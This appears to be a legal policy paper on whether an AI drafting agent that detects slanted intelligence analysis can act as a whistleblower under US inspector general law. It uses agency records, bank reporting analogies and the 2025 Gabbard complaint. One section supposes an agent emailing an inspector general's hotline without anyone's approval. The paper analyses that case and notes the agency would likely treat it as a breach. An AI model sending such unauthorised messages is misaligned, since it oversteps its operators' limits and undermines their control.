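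A separate argument against counting an AI system as the complainant rests on the words "intends to report to Congress". In the copyright case, the D.C. Circuit said that "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything." The Federal Circuit was more careful about a related requirement, that inventors swear they believe themselves to be the original inventor. It did not decide whether an AI system can form beliefs, and observed that Thaler had made the necessary statements himself on behalf of DABUS.

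An agentic AI system can generate a plan to report something to Congress, follow it over many steps and describe it when asked. Whether that amounts to an intention is a question in the philosophy of mind, but an inspector general has to judge human intentions mostly from words and conduct too. The law also attributes intentions to companies, though it does so through the people who act for them. A lawyer who wanted to exclude the agent would therefore have a stronger argument that it is not an "employee" than that it has no intentions.

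### The analyst, the approving official and the agency

The analyst who was using the agent is the simplest candidate. As an employee of an element of the intelligence community, the analyst can complain about the senior official's edit. Section 3033 doesn't require first-hand knowledge, so it wouldn't matter that the analyst learned of the edit from the agent's warning.

If the agent had sent the message itself from the analyst's email account, the inspector general would see the analyst's name on a complaint that the analyst had not written and might not agree with. The requirement to confirm an intention to tell Congress is a useful safeguard, because the office would presumably contact the analyst before the 14 days began. Strictly, the period starts when "the employee who reported the complaint" confirms, so an analyst who agreed with the message should submit it again in his or her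 own name.

Suppose that months earlier another official approved a function that lets the agent send certain warnings to the inspector general. This official is also an employee, but the approval covered warnings in general. The statute requires the employee to confirm an intention to report "that complaint or information" to Congress, so the intention must concern a particular complaint. An official who had never heard of the weapons assessment could hardly have intended to report a complaint about it.

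The approval might still show that the agent was permitted to contact the inspector general, which matters for other reasons. The approving official could also read the warning and decide to complain. Awkwardly, the official who approved the function might also be the one who later altered the assessment.

The agency that deployed the agent can't be the complainant under section 3033, because it is the "element" that employees work for and can't be its own employee. The head of the agency could tell the committees about the edit through the agency's normal dealings with Congress.

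### The vendor and its engineer

Suppose an engineer with a security clearance works for the company that supplies the model and maintains the agent on the classified network. While looking into a fault, the engineer reads the log and finds the instruction to delete the contrary report. If the company is a contractor to the intelligence community, the engineer can complain as a contractor's employee, on the same terms as the analyst. This remains true after the engineer leaves the company, provided the complaint relates to their time there.

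A vendor might not count as a contractor if it sells its model through another firm, such as a cloud computing company that holds the government contract. Section 3033 mentions contractors but not subcontractors. The intelligence community's law on reprisals names subcontractors, so a strict reader could argue that Congress left them out of the complaint procedure on purpose. A more generous reader could say that a subcontractor whose staff work on an agency's classified network is a contractor "to the intelligence community" in the ordinary sense. Agencies could avoid the question by making the vendor a direct party to the contract.

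The vendor's own status is less clear. The vendor is a contractor, but section 3033 covers employees of a contractor. A manager who learned of the edit from the engineer could complain as an employee of the vendor, but the vendor itself could not complain.

One phrase in Section 416 might include the company. Most of the section's provisions also refer to an employee of an agency "or of a contractor". But subsection (b)(1)(D), a catch-all for certain other intelligence agencies, covers "Any other employee of, or contractor to," such an agency, in the text on PolicyRisk. Read literally, this allows the contractor itself to complain, and government contractors are often companies. Following the Supreme Court's approach in the torture case, a court would try to give effect to Congress's choice of different words.

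The context favours a narrower reading, in which "contractor" means a human being who works for an agency under a personal contract. The contractor must be one "who intends" to report to Congress, and later provisions refer to "the employee" and to an "individual" who has made a submission. In December 2024, Congress also added a definition of "employee" that includes a "former contractor" if the complaint relates to the contractor's time in that role. Comparing former contractors with former employees makes more sense for a consultant whose contract has ended than for a corporation.

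The drafting is too loose to rule the company out. The 2024 definition mentions former contractors but not current ones, so read literally, it counts a former contractor as an "employee" for the later steps but might not count a current one. Congress can't have intended that. Its drafters presumably assumed that current contractors were already covered, which is some evidence that they did not choose every word carefully. A company could therefore argue that it can use subsection (b)(1)(D), though it would probably lose.

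Even a win for the company would not help the AI agent, because the agent hasn't made a contract with anyone. The vendor is the party to the contract, and the agency receives the vendor's software under it. The D.C. Circuit recounts that the Copyright Office's review board also relied on the lack of a contract when it rejected Thaler's claim that the Creativity Machine had worked for him.

### Carrying a complaint through

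Besides sending a message, a complainant must confirm the intention to tell Congress and receive the inspector general's notices. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, an employee who wants to contact the committees directly must first send the DNI, through the inspector general, a statement and a notice of that intention. The employee must then obtain and follow the DNI's directions on security.

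An AI agent with access to email could produce most of the right outputs. If the inspector general's office asked whether the agent intended to report the matter to Congress, it could say yes. It could also file the notices and follow simple directions about which system to use. So the objection that software cannot perform these acts is too strong.

The more serious difficulty is identifying which agent is the complainant. The agency may run the same model in hundreds of separate sessions at once, only one of which contained the weapons assessment. That session could have ended before the first notice arrived. An administrator could start a new session and give it the old log, but the new session might answer the question about Congress differently. It would then be unclear whether the complainant had changed its mind or a different system had answered.

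This would also give the agency too much control over the complaint. The procedure stops if the complainant drops the intention to tell Congress. An administrator could cause that by adding a line to the agent's instructions, perhaps without knowing that a complaint existed, or perhaps at the senior official's request. Officials can pressure a human complainant too, but they can't rewrite that person's intentions, and reprisal law gives the person some protection.

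A lawyer represents a client whom the law already recognizes, so a person who offered to confirm the agent's intention and receive its notices would not be acting as a lawyer does. If that person told the inspector general that the agent wanted Congress to know, they would be relaying text. An employee who personally wanted Congress to know could say so and become the complainant.

### Machine statements in the law of evidence

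Courts have faced a similar question about who, if anyone, is speaking when a machine produces information. The rule against hearsay generally bars a party from using an out-of-court statement to prove that what it asserts is true, partly because the other side can't cross-examine the absent speaker, whom the rules call the declarant. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines a declarant as the "person" who made the statement, and a statement as a person's assertion. A machine that produces a reading without human input into its content is therefore not a declarant, and the reading isn't hearsay.

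In *United States v. Washington* (2007), the Fourth Circuit held that the data from a machine that tested a driver's blood were not statements by the laboratory technicians who ran it. The Ninth Circuit took a similar approach in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), where prosecutors used a Google Earth image to show that border agents had arrested a man on the US side of the border. The program had placed a labelled pin on the map at a set of coordinates. The court reasoned that the pin was not hearsay because it was placed and labelled automatically, though it would have been if a person had done this by hand.

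Under these cases, courts still address the risk of machine error by asking whether the process was reliable and whether the output is what the party says it is. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert.

In the agent's log, the senior official's typed instruction would be a human statement stored by a machine, and the time stamp beside it would be ordinary machine data. The agent's comment that the edit removes contrary evidence is harder to classify. No person wrote it, but its content depends on the intelligence reports, people's instructions and a model that engineers trained on human writing. If the analyst had told the agent to write that the official was lying, it would be natural to treat the analyst as the source.

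Evidence law thus allows information to count as evidence even if no one asserted it. The urgent-concern procedure has a different purpose and doesn't depend on the hearsay rule, so the comparison can't show who may complain. It does show that the agent's log can still be useful even if the agent isn't a complainant. An inspector general could check the analyst's account against the log, as a court checks a driver's account against a blood test.

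### What an inspector general could do anyway

An inspector general might still treat the agent as a complainant. Two provisions seem to make that possible in practice, even if Congress didn't intend it.

One provision gives the inspector general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is a matter of urgent concern. Congress added it in March 2022, after the Office of Legal Counsel had overruled the inspector general on the complaint about President Trump's phone call and concluded that the DNI did not have to forward it. The same rule applies under section 416, but it appears only in a note to the printed text, as does the newer definition of an urgent concern.

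The other provision bars courts from reviewing any action that the inspector general or the DNI takes under the procedure. A senior official who objected that software had no right to accuse anyone would therefore struggle to get a court to hear the objection. In rare cases, courts have stepped in despite such a bar when an agency plainly exceeded its powers, as the Supreme Court did in *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). The official would also have to show that forwarding the complaint to two committees that meet mostly in secret caused a concrete injury.

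But the inspector general's sole authority is only to decide whether the complaint concerns the kind of wrongdoing the procedure covers. Section 3033 doesn't give the inspector general the final word on whether the complainant is an employee. The Office of Legal Counsel could therefore advise the DNI that a report from an AI system falls outside the procedure without contradicting the inspector general's finding that slanting the assessment was an urgent concern.

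The DNI would have a decent argument for following that advice. The DNI has seven days to forward a complaint that the inspector general sends on under the procedure, and the procedure covers complaints that an employee has reported. The DNI could argue that if there was no employee, the seven days never began. The bar on judicial review also protects the DNI, so probably no court could order the DNI to forward the complaint, even if the inspector general had read the statute more generously.

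The inspector general would still have one way to tell Congress about the dispute. Section 3033 requires an immediate report to the intelligence committees when the inspector general can't resolve a difference with the DNI that affects the inspector general's duties. The committees would learn that the two disagreed over a machine report and could press the DNI to release it. But it would be much easier for the inspector general to ask the analyst at the start whether he or she wanted to file a complaint.

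## What an inspector general may receive from a machine

An inspector general can look into a slanted assessment without a complainant. Outside the urgent-concern procedure, section 3033 also lets the IC IG open an inquiry without hearing from anyone, or take information from people who can't use that procedure. An AI agent that can't file a complaint may still supply the information that starts an investigation, although the inspector general then has far fewer deadlines to meet.

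### Complaints and information

An urgent-concern complaint sets deadlines for the inspector general and the DNI. Information is anything the inspector general has learned, and what happens next is mostly up to the inspector general. The sentence "The official deleted the contrary report" is part of a complaint if the analyst submits it and confirms an intention to tell Congress, but it is information if an investigator finds it in the agent's log.

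Section 3033, as reproduced on PolicyRisk, authorizes the IC IG to receive "complaints or information from any person". The person doesn't have to work for the government. The complaint or information must concern an activity within the DNI's responsibilities that involves a violation of laws, rules or regulations, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a danger to public health and safety.

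This list suits slanted analysis better than the definition of an urgent concern does in one way, because it covers violations of rules. Breaking Directive 203 is probably not a "violation of law", but the directive is easier to describe as a rule. The list is also narrower, because it still requires a link to the DNI's responsibilities, which the urgent-concern definition no longer does. If a military command slanted analysis meant only for its own operations, the Defense Department's inspector general might be the right one to tell.

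Software may not be a "person", which would put a machine report outside this provision. But the IC IG also has a broader power, which doesn't mention sources, to make whatever investigations of the DNI's programmes the inspector general judges "necessary or desirable". A newspaper article, an odd figure in an audit or an email from an AI agent could prompt one. The CIA's inspector general can also start inquiries independently, under the statute in Counsel Stack's *Inspector General for Agency*.

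Section 3033 does not bar an inspector general from reading a message sent by software. That does not settle whether the agent was allowed to send it, especially if the message contains classified information. Similarly, police can generally use what a burglar tells them about a house he broke into, even though the break-in was a crime.

To protect vital national security interests, the DNI may forbid the inspector general to begin, continue or finish an investigation, inspection, audit or review. This power does not cover the receipt of information. The DNI gives the intelligence committees reasons for using it, and the inspector general may comment to the committees on those reasons. If the DNI stopped an inquiry into the weapons assessment, the inspector general would still know what the alert contained and could mention it in those comments.

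### Which duties fall away

Without an employee's complaint, most of the timetable disappears.

| | Employee's urgent concern | Information from an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on credibility | Within 14 days of the employee's confirmation | No deadline |
| Report to the DNI | The inspector general sends the complaint and the decision | Immediately, but only for a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem |
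| Report to the intelligence committees | The DNI forwards the complaint within seven days | The DNI forwards any such report within seven days |
| Notice to the sender | Within three days of each action | None |
| Direct contact with the committees | Allowed on conditions | No provision |

Congress could hear about a very serious problem sooner this way, in about a week instead of three. But the inspector general would first have to conclude that the problem was that serious, which could take months. With an employee's complaint, the inspector general must decide within 14 days, even if still unsure.

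Some other duties apply whatever the source. The IC IG must notify the committees immediately when an inquiry focuses on certain senior officials, including agency heads and presidential or DNI appointees, according to the Legal Information Institute's *50 U.S. Code § 3033*. If the senior official in the running case held such a post, Congress would learn of the inquiry quickly. An inquiry into a middle manager would not trigger the notice. The duty to report suspected federal crimes to the Attorney General covers "information", so it applies to a machine report too.

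The analyst may be worse off if the agent sends the report. Section 3033 generally forbids the inspector general from identifying an employee who has supplied a complaint or information. An analyst who hasn't supplied either may not be entitled to that confidentiality, even though the agent's log could name them.

A machine report could also go no further than a single agency. A 2019 law required the IC IG to set up a system of monthly notices about complaints that whistleblowers make to the agencies' own inspectors general. A note to section 3033 defines a whistleblower as a "person" who makes a protected disclosure, so an agency's inspector general could reasonably conclude that an alert from software doesn't belong in the notice.

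### Getting the agent's records

To check an alert, an inspector general would need the agent's log, the earlier drafts and the deleted report. The IC IG has a right to see all of them but can't force an agency to hand them over. The IC IG can't subpoena another part of the government, and only the DNI or another intelligence official can discipline an employee who refuses to cooperate.

Christopher Fox, the current IC IG, wrote in his *Statement for the Record* (2026) for a closed hearing of the House intelligence committee that without enforcement, the law on access is "merely ornamental". He described an urgent-concern complaint he received in January 2026 about another agency's investigation of ODNI staff. When one of his investigators asked that agency's inspector general about any reviews of the matter, the office answered that it knew of no "responsive documents", although it had begun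 its own review eight days earlier. On the fourteenth day, Fox had to rule on the complaint without being confident that his team had the evidence it needed. He doesn't name the agency, so there is no reply to compare with his account.

The IC IG can subpoena private companies, and a court can enforce the subpoena. If the vendor held a copy of the agent's log, a subpoena might be the quickest way to get it. The vendor would probably object that the log belongs to the agency, and on a classified network the agency may have the only copy. Section 3033 doesn't require the agency to keep the log. The Federal Records Act limits what agencies may destroy, but the agency would initially decide whether a session log is a record.

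### How banks report what their software flags

US banks have used software to flag suspicious transactions for decades. Under the Bank Secrecy Act and Treasury regulations, a bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves, for example, the proceeds of crime. At a large bank, employees review the software's alerts, close most of them, and report the rest to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023.

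A bank normally has 30 days to file a report after it first detects facts that may call for one. Under the manual that federal bank examiners use, an alert from monitoring software doesn't start this period by itself. The period starts when the bank has looked into the alert and knows, or has reason to suspect, that something is wrong. Examiners expect banks to review alerts promptly, so a bank can't put off the deadline indefinitely by leaving them unread.

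Legally, the bank makes the report. It must appoint someone to run its compliance programme, and the law protects the bank and its staff from lawsuits over what they report. The bank is also responsible if the monitoring fails. From 2009 to 2014, U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts its software produced at what its available staff could review. It agreed in 2018 to pay $613 million over this and other failings. In 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Employees had warned him that the compliance team was dangerously understaffed.

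Under a similar rule for intelligence agencies, an AI agent's flag would count as a lead, the agency would be responsible for what it reported, and a named official could be punished for weakening the system. The deadline would start when a person had reason to believe the flag.

The comparison with banks is limited because banks have a duty to report suspicious transactions, while neither section 3033 nor Directive 203 obliges an agency to send signs of slanted analysis to an inspector general. An intelligence agency would also be reporting its own senior officials, whereas banks mostly report their customers, so the agency has a stronger reason to make the software less sensitive.

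### An alert function the agency has approved

The agency in the running case could set up its drafting agent to alert the inspector general whenever someone raises a confidence level without adding a source, or deletes the only contrary report. The head of the agency, or an official acting for the head, would approve the function, and security staff would approve the connection. No intelligence agency appears to have announced anything like this, but the CIA's deputy director has described a comparison of drafts against tradecraft standards that could perform much of this function.

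Each alert would still be a machine report, because nobody would decide to send it. But an official would have decided in advance that the inspector general should receive such alerts, so the agency could fairly be treated as the source, as the bank is. It would then also matter less whether software is a "person".

This route can leave the inspector general a very good record, including the written approval, the version of the rule in force that day, the text before and after the edit, and the time of each change. Some alerts might have to contain only a file number, because not everyone in the inspector general's office can see every compartment.

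The agency could block the route by never approving the function or by switching it off. It could also weaken the function less visibly by counting only very large deletions, capping the number of alerts as U.S. Bank did, or sending alerts first to the office of the official they concern. These changes would be harder to hide if the approval required the agency to tell the inspector general about every change to the settings.

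### A request from the inspector general

The inspector general could instead ask the agency for the flags without waiting for a complaint, because the inspector general decides which inquiries are worthwhile. If the agency already stores its flags, they are records, and section 3033 gives the inspector general direct access to them. The inspector general has a weaker claim to a live feed that the agency would have to build, because the agency could call that "assistance". The IC IG needs the DNI's agreement to request assistance, and an agency has to provide it only "insofar as is practicable".

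A monthly request for stored flags would therefore be easier to defend legally than a live feed, but it would be too slow to stop a misleading assessment from reaching the President.

The record would include the request, the agency's answer, even if it was a refusal, and anything the agency handed over. In twice-yearly reports, which go to the committees through the DNI, the IC IG must certify whether the office had full access to the information it needed. If the inspector general tries every alternative and still can't get important documents, he or she must tell the committees immediately.

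An agency could delay its answer or hand over flags without the drafts that would explain them. The DNI could refuse to agree to a live feed, or stop the inquiry and give the committees the reasons. This route is probably the hardest of the three to block without Congress finding out.

An inspector general also has reasons not to want a feed. Under government auditing standards, auditors should avoid reviewing their own work, so an inspector general who had written the agent's rules would be badly placed to audit them later. Analysts might also write more cautiously if they knew that software was passing their drafts to an investigator, which would work against the system's purpose of protecting frank analysis.

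### Human adoption

The analyst who sees the agent's warning can check it and file a complaint. The analyst might open the draft's history, confirm that the contrary report was removed, read that report, and ask the official to explain the edit. Depending on the answer, they may report the whole edit, report only the change in confidence level, or drop the matter.

An analyst doesn't need authorization to forward an agent's flag to the inspector general. Section 3033 gives employees the right to complain, whether or not the agency has approved the agent. The law doesn't require the analyst to check the flag first, but it withdraws protection from reprisal if the analyst knew the information was false or showed "willful disregard" for whether it was true. That alone would make it unwise to forward a flag unread.

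The official record consists of the complaint, the date the analyst confirms that they intend to tell Congress, and the inspector general's notices. The agent's log can support all of these, so the analyst should identify the session and ask the inspector general to preserve its log.

The easiest way to block human adoption is to keep the analyst from seeing the warning. An administrator could hide such warnings from ordinary users or send them only to managers. The analyst might also lack access to the compartment that holds the contrary report, or be afraid to complain. Once the analyst has filed and confirmed, the deadlines apply. The DNI could still try to forbid an investigation, and might argue that the inspector general's assessment of credibility is a "review" that the DNI can stop. That argument would be weak, because under section 3033 the inspector general "shall" make that assessment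 within 14 days.

An investigator in the IC IG's office could in principle adopt the flag too. The office is part of ODNI, an element of the intelligence community, so its investigators are employees who can complain. But the inspector general would then be judging a complaint from his own staff, so it would be much better to find the analyst.

### A message that nobody approved

If the agent emails the IC IG's hotline when nobody has approved an alert function, requested its flags or adopted its warning, the inspector general can still read the message and open an inquiry. But the agency will probably treat the message as a malfunction or a security breach, and may have good reason to.

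The record would also be less complete. There might be an email and a session log, but no approved rule explaining what the agent was supposed to report or why it picked this edit. The inspector general would have to find out whether someone had told the agent to send the message, perhaps to make an accusation anonymously. Meanwhile, the agency might shut the agent down and, unless somebody acted quickly, lose the log.

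The agency can also easily stop the agent from emailing an inspector general by removing its access to email or limiting the addresses it can write to, and ordinary security policy would justify either. An inspector general who wants to hear about this sort of edit would do better to ask in advance to receive the agent's flags.

### How independent inspectors general are

All of these routes rely on an inspector general who is willing to annoy powerful officials. Since January 2025, doing so has become riskier.

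President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025 and at least four more over the following year, according to Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. The 17 included the Defense Department's inspector general, who takes complaints from employees of several large intelligence agencies. Presidents Obama and Biden had each removed one inspector general. The dismissal emails cited "changing priorities". Trump said the people he had fired were "not my people" and called such dismissals "a very common thing to do".

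Eight of the inspectors general Trump fired sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that he had broken the law by firing them without giving Congress advance notice or reasons. She did not reinstate them, because she found they had not shown irreparable harm. The IC IG's statute has a similar rule. The ruling suggests that a president who fired the IC IG without following that rule would be breaking the law, but that the inspector general might not get the job back.

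The White House budget office also withheld money from the council that supports inspectors general across the government. It told reporters that inspectors general were "corrupt, partisan" and had sometimes lied to the public, according to CREW's *CIGIE complaint* (2025), a watchdog group's lawsuit. OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund* shows that the office then released about $4.3 million of the council's $27.6 million for the first quarter of fiscal year 2026.

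The administration's allies do have some evidence that inspectors general don't police themselves well. The council's Integrity Committee handles complaints against inspectors general and their senior staff, so an analyst might go there if an inspector general buried an alert. *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations between October 2020 and March 2025. The law gives the committee 150 days for an investigation, but the fastest of the five GAO looked at had taken 427 days.

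GAO also found that one manager had been deciding alone which complaints were frivolous, although the committee's policy required a lawyer to check. An inspector general's office that received thousands of machine alerts could easily end up letting one person screen them alone too.

GAO did not examine the dismissals. It made eight recommendations, which the council accepted. *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that some House Republicans cited the findings in support of a bill to abolish the council. Abolishing it would remove a flawed check on inspectors general, but it wouldn't protect any of them from dismissal.

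Fox was a senior adviser to Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, before the Senate confirmed him in October 2025 to oversee her office. Pasternak regards this as a conflict of interest. Jay Clayton has since replaced Gabbard, so Fox no longer oversees his former boss.

Fox's statement to the House committee is bold, but it mostly criticizes agencies and career officials. His main example involves a complaint about another agency's treatment of ODNI staff. This doesn't show that he would ignore a complaint about political appointees. But a machine report that an agency official had slanted an assessment against the administration's policy would test his independence less than a report about an edit the White House wanted.

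### New powers in the House intelligence bill

The House intelligence committee approved its intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 20 July 2026. The bill would give the IC IG the same law enforcement powers as inspectors general of cabinet departments, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. This could work as it does in a separate bill from June, the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act of 2026* (2026), which would extend section 406(f) of title 5 to the IC IG's office. That section lets an inspector general's agents carry firearms, make arrests, and seek and carry out search warrants.

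Fox has given examples of why he wants these powers. In one, a contractor had searched 159 people's security files without authorization, and his office had to wait 16 months for coordination with the FBI before it could first interview the suspect. He also expects the June bill to let his investigators compel testimony, but section 406(f) doesn't mention that power.

The new powers would help with slanted analysis only if there was also evidence of a crime, such as a deliberate lie to Congress. A judge won't issue a search warrant just because an official broke Directive 203. Fox's other request would be more useful in most cases of slanting. He wants explicit power to inspect every intelligence system, with no exception for "novel technologies". That power would presumably cover an AI agent and its logs. The June bill doesn't include it, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence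 doesn't list it in its summary of the larger bill.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill has no section on law enforcement powers for the IC IG, but one section, judging by its heading, denies police, subpoena and law enforcement powers to the DNI. If Congress combined the two bills, it would need to make clear that this restriction doesn't apply to the IC IG, who works within the DNI's office.

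## Taking a concern to the congressional intelligence committees

An employee whose complaint the inspector general has turned down can sometimes take it to the intelligence committees in person. To do so, the employee must go through the inspector general and get instructions from the DNI. An employee with a complaint about the DNI asked for those instructions in June 2025 and still hadn't received them more than eight months later.

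### When an employee may contact the committees directly

Section 3033 lets an employee contact the committees directly if the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or fails to send it to the DNI in accurate form, for example by leaving out the main allegation. The employee must first send the DNI, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact the committees. The employee must then obtain, also through the inspector general, the DNI's instructions on how to contact the committees safely (called security direction) and follow them. These instructions might specify a secure room, the staff who may attend and how to carry the documents.

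"Does not find credible" covers both a complaint the inspector general finds false and one whose credibility the inspector general still can't determine after 14 days. The IC IG's office treated the 2025 complaint as the second kind.

If the inspector general finds the complaint credible and forwards it accurately, the employee has no right to contact the committees directly, because the DNI must send them the complaint within seven days. Section 3033 doesn't provide for a DNI who refuses. In 2019, the acting DNI withheld the complaint about President Trump's phone call on the advice of the Office of Legal Counsel, and the committees received it only when the White House released it that September. Read literally, the section gave that complainant no right to contact the committees directly, because the inspector general had found the complaint credible.

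An employee also loses the direct route if the inspector general decides that the complaint isn't an urgent concern. This matters a lot for slanted analysis because of the reasons the office has given for rejecting complaints. The Intelligence Community Inspector General rejected a recent complaint about abuse of authority on the grounds that the complainant had no first-hand knowledge of the officials' intent and was mostly speculating about their motives. The office rejected another, about an alleged order to collect intelligence on US persons, citing contradictory witnesses and missing records.

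Those are mainly reasons to doubt that a complaint is true. The office concluded, however, that the complaints did not meet the definition of an urgent concern, which ended the procedure. If it had found them "not credible" instead, both complainants could still have approached the committees. Fox's predecessor, acting inspector general Tamara Johnson, asked whether the allegations in the 2025 complaint would be an urgent concern if true, and considered their credibility separately. Johnson's method fits the statute better and would also give a better chance to complaints about slanting, which nearly always involve an official's motives.

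### Telling a committee only that a complaint exists

Anyone who has submitted a complaint under section 3033 may tell a member or staff member of either committee that they submitted it and when. They can do this without direction from the DNI or a ruling on the complaint's credibility. DeVine describes the same right for employees who complain to the inspectors general of the Defense Department's intelligence agencies.

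This right doesn't cover what the complaint is about. In the running case, the analyst could tell a committee staffer, "I filed a complaint with the inspector general on 3 March", but could not mention the weapons assessment. The staffer could then ask the inspector general about the complaint, but without knowing its subject or how serious it was.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In mid-April 2025, an intelligence employee gave the IC IG's office a one-page complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI. The employee left out compartmented information because they didn't know who would read the complaint, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the employee's lawyers.

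Fox later summarized the two allegations for the committees. One was that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes. The other was that an agency's general counsel's office had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, also for political purposes. Neither allegation concerned slanted analysis itself, but withholding an accurate report can mislead its intended readers as badly as altering it.

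Investigators asked for the underlying evidence, which was compartmented. The employee had supplied it by 21 May, which the IC IG's office treats as the filing date. In between, on 9 May, Gabbard placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the IC IG's office. He reported to her, according to a Washington Post article that the lawyers quote. Her press secretary told the newspaper that Kirk had found "overwhelming and intentional politicization" by the inspector general's team. The lawyers don't allege that Kirk handled this complaint.

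Johnson finished her review on 4 June, the fourteenth day. She concluded that the allegations, if true, were an urgent concern, but she could not determine whether they appeared credible. On 6 June, her office told the employee this and explained the conditions for direct contact. The employee gave notice the same day, and the office's acting counsel asked ODNI's acting general counsel for security direction.

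On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, Johnson issued a second determination. She found that the first allegation did not appear credible, and she still could not assess the second. The office closed the complaint administratively that month and investigated no further, CBS News reported. But it believed the employee could still go to the committees, and it asked ODNI for the security direction at least once a month. The lawyers learned of the second determination only in February 2026, long after the three-day deadline for telling the employee.

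Fox took over in October. ODNI's general counsel told him that "complexity in the classification" had contributed to the delay, according to Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*. On 21 November, the employee's lawyers renewed the request in a letter to Gabbard, sent through the IC IG and copied to both committees. When Fox met Gabbard in December, she said she had been unaware of the issue and promised guidance as soon as practicable. On 30 January 2026, she gave final approval for the complaint to go to Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*.

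On 2 February, the Wall Street Journal revealed that the complaint existed, and Fox wrote to the committees about it. That week, his office hand-delivered a heavily redacted copy to the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in both chambers and the senior Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee). They had to return it after reading it and could not take notes.

The employee still had no security direction. On 3 February, one of the lawyers, Andrew Bakaj, sent Gabbard Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026), which gave her three days to provide it. Otherwise, he would contact the committees on 9 February to give them an unclassified briefing on her conduct and the underlying intelligence concerns. Bakaj, who was eligible for top secret information, also asked ODNI to admit him to the matter. He received a reply from ODNI's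 general counsel, Jack Dever, on the morning of the 9th, but it did not include the direction. Bakaj did write to the committees that day, but his letter, Whistleblower Aid's *Matter Concerning Highly Sensitive Intelligence Community Whistleblower Disclosure* (2026), mostly asks for their help in getting an answer from Gabbard.

The direction still hadn't come by 24 February, according to *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). By then Warner and Himes, the senior Democrats on the two committees, were in a second dispute, over the intelligence report behind the complaint. The Gang of Eight had asked to see the report, and ODNI had refused to provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege", which lets a president withhold certain confidential communications. Warner and Himes called using the privilege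 for such a report unprecedented and asked whether the President had asserted it himself.

Gabbard has since left office. There has apparently been no public word on whether the employee ever received the direction.

### Who was right about the delay

In his letter, as the lawyers quote it, Dever wrote that Gabbard had followed the law throughout and that the law sets no deadline for security direction. He said that delivery to the Gang of Eight had satisfied ODNI's duty to notify Congress, and that the employee could still tell Congress about the "fact of" the complaint, but not its contents. He blamed the classification problem on the employee, who he said had put highly classified intelligence in the intake form.

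Gabbard called the accusation that she had hidden the complaint "a blatant lie", according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*. She said she had never possessed it and had first seen it two weeks earlier, when she reviewed it to provide guidance on sharing it. She also pointed out that neither Johnson nor Fox had found it credible.

The lawyers replied that the right to mention a complaint's existence is separate from the right to submit the complaint itself. They argued that section 3033 lets the DNI direct how an employee contacts the committees, but gives the DNI no power to prevent that contact by invoking classification or executive privilege. They also disputed Dever's account of the intake form and thought the delay was hard to explain except as deliberate obstruction.

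Fox would not have called the complaint an urgent concern, but he respected his predecessor's decision and sent it on, according to PBS News' *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard*. He wrote that the underlying report was the most sensitive his office had received in an urgent-concern complaint. The agency that produced it would normally share it only in oral briefings to the Gang of Eight. Only one earlier complaint, in 2020, had required hand delivery. In June 2026, Fox told the House committee that a review of his office's urgent-concern cases had found "systemic delays and coordination problems". The office had received 52 such complaints in five fiscal years. In his statement, Fox did not discuss the months this employee spent waiting for the DNI.

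Section 3033 sets no deadline, as Dever said, but if the DNI can wait forever, the DNI can veto any direct contact, and the provision would have almost no point. The report's sensitivity could justify a delay of some weeks, but it's a poor excuse for eight months, especially as Fox described an established way of briefing Congress on such material. If Gabbard really didn't know about the request until December, her staff was largely at fault before then, but the effect on the employee was the same.

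The delivery to the Gang of Eight was also a poor substitute for direct contact, because eight leaders reading a redacted document can't ask its author what it leaves out. Section 3033 refers to the committees, not their leaders. In June 2025, when the Senate committee asked Dever when it was appropriate to brief only the leaders, he mentioned only covert action, meaning secret operations in which the government hides its role. In his answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for John Dever* (2025), he also promised whistleblowers all the protections the law gives them, "including access to Congress".

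The lawyers threatened to sue if the direction didn't arrive by 13 February. They would have had to get around the bar on judicial review, which covers any "action" the DNI takes under the procedure. They could have argued that doing nothing isn't an action, but that argument might well have failed, because the general statute on administrative procedure defines agency action to include a failure to act.

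The worst feature of the case is that the person the complaint was about controlled the last step, security direction. Section 3033 has no conflict-of-interest rule for that step or for forwarding a complaint.

### What section 306 would change

Section 306 of the Senate's intelligence bill, S. 4615, addresses the delay. The employee would still have to obtain and follow security direction unless the Director fails to provide it within seven calendar days after the employee submits the statement of the complaint. The same change would apply to complaints made through the CIA's inspector general, where the CIA's director gives the direction.

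If section 306 had been law in 2025, Gabbard would have had until 13 June to respond, and the employee could have approached the committees the next day. ODNI might have argued that the seven days hadn't begun because the statement never reached Gabbard personally. The bill's wording favours the employee, since the period starts when the employee furnishes the statement. But the employee must furnish it "to the Director, through the Inspector General", so a slow inspector general could still delay the process.

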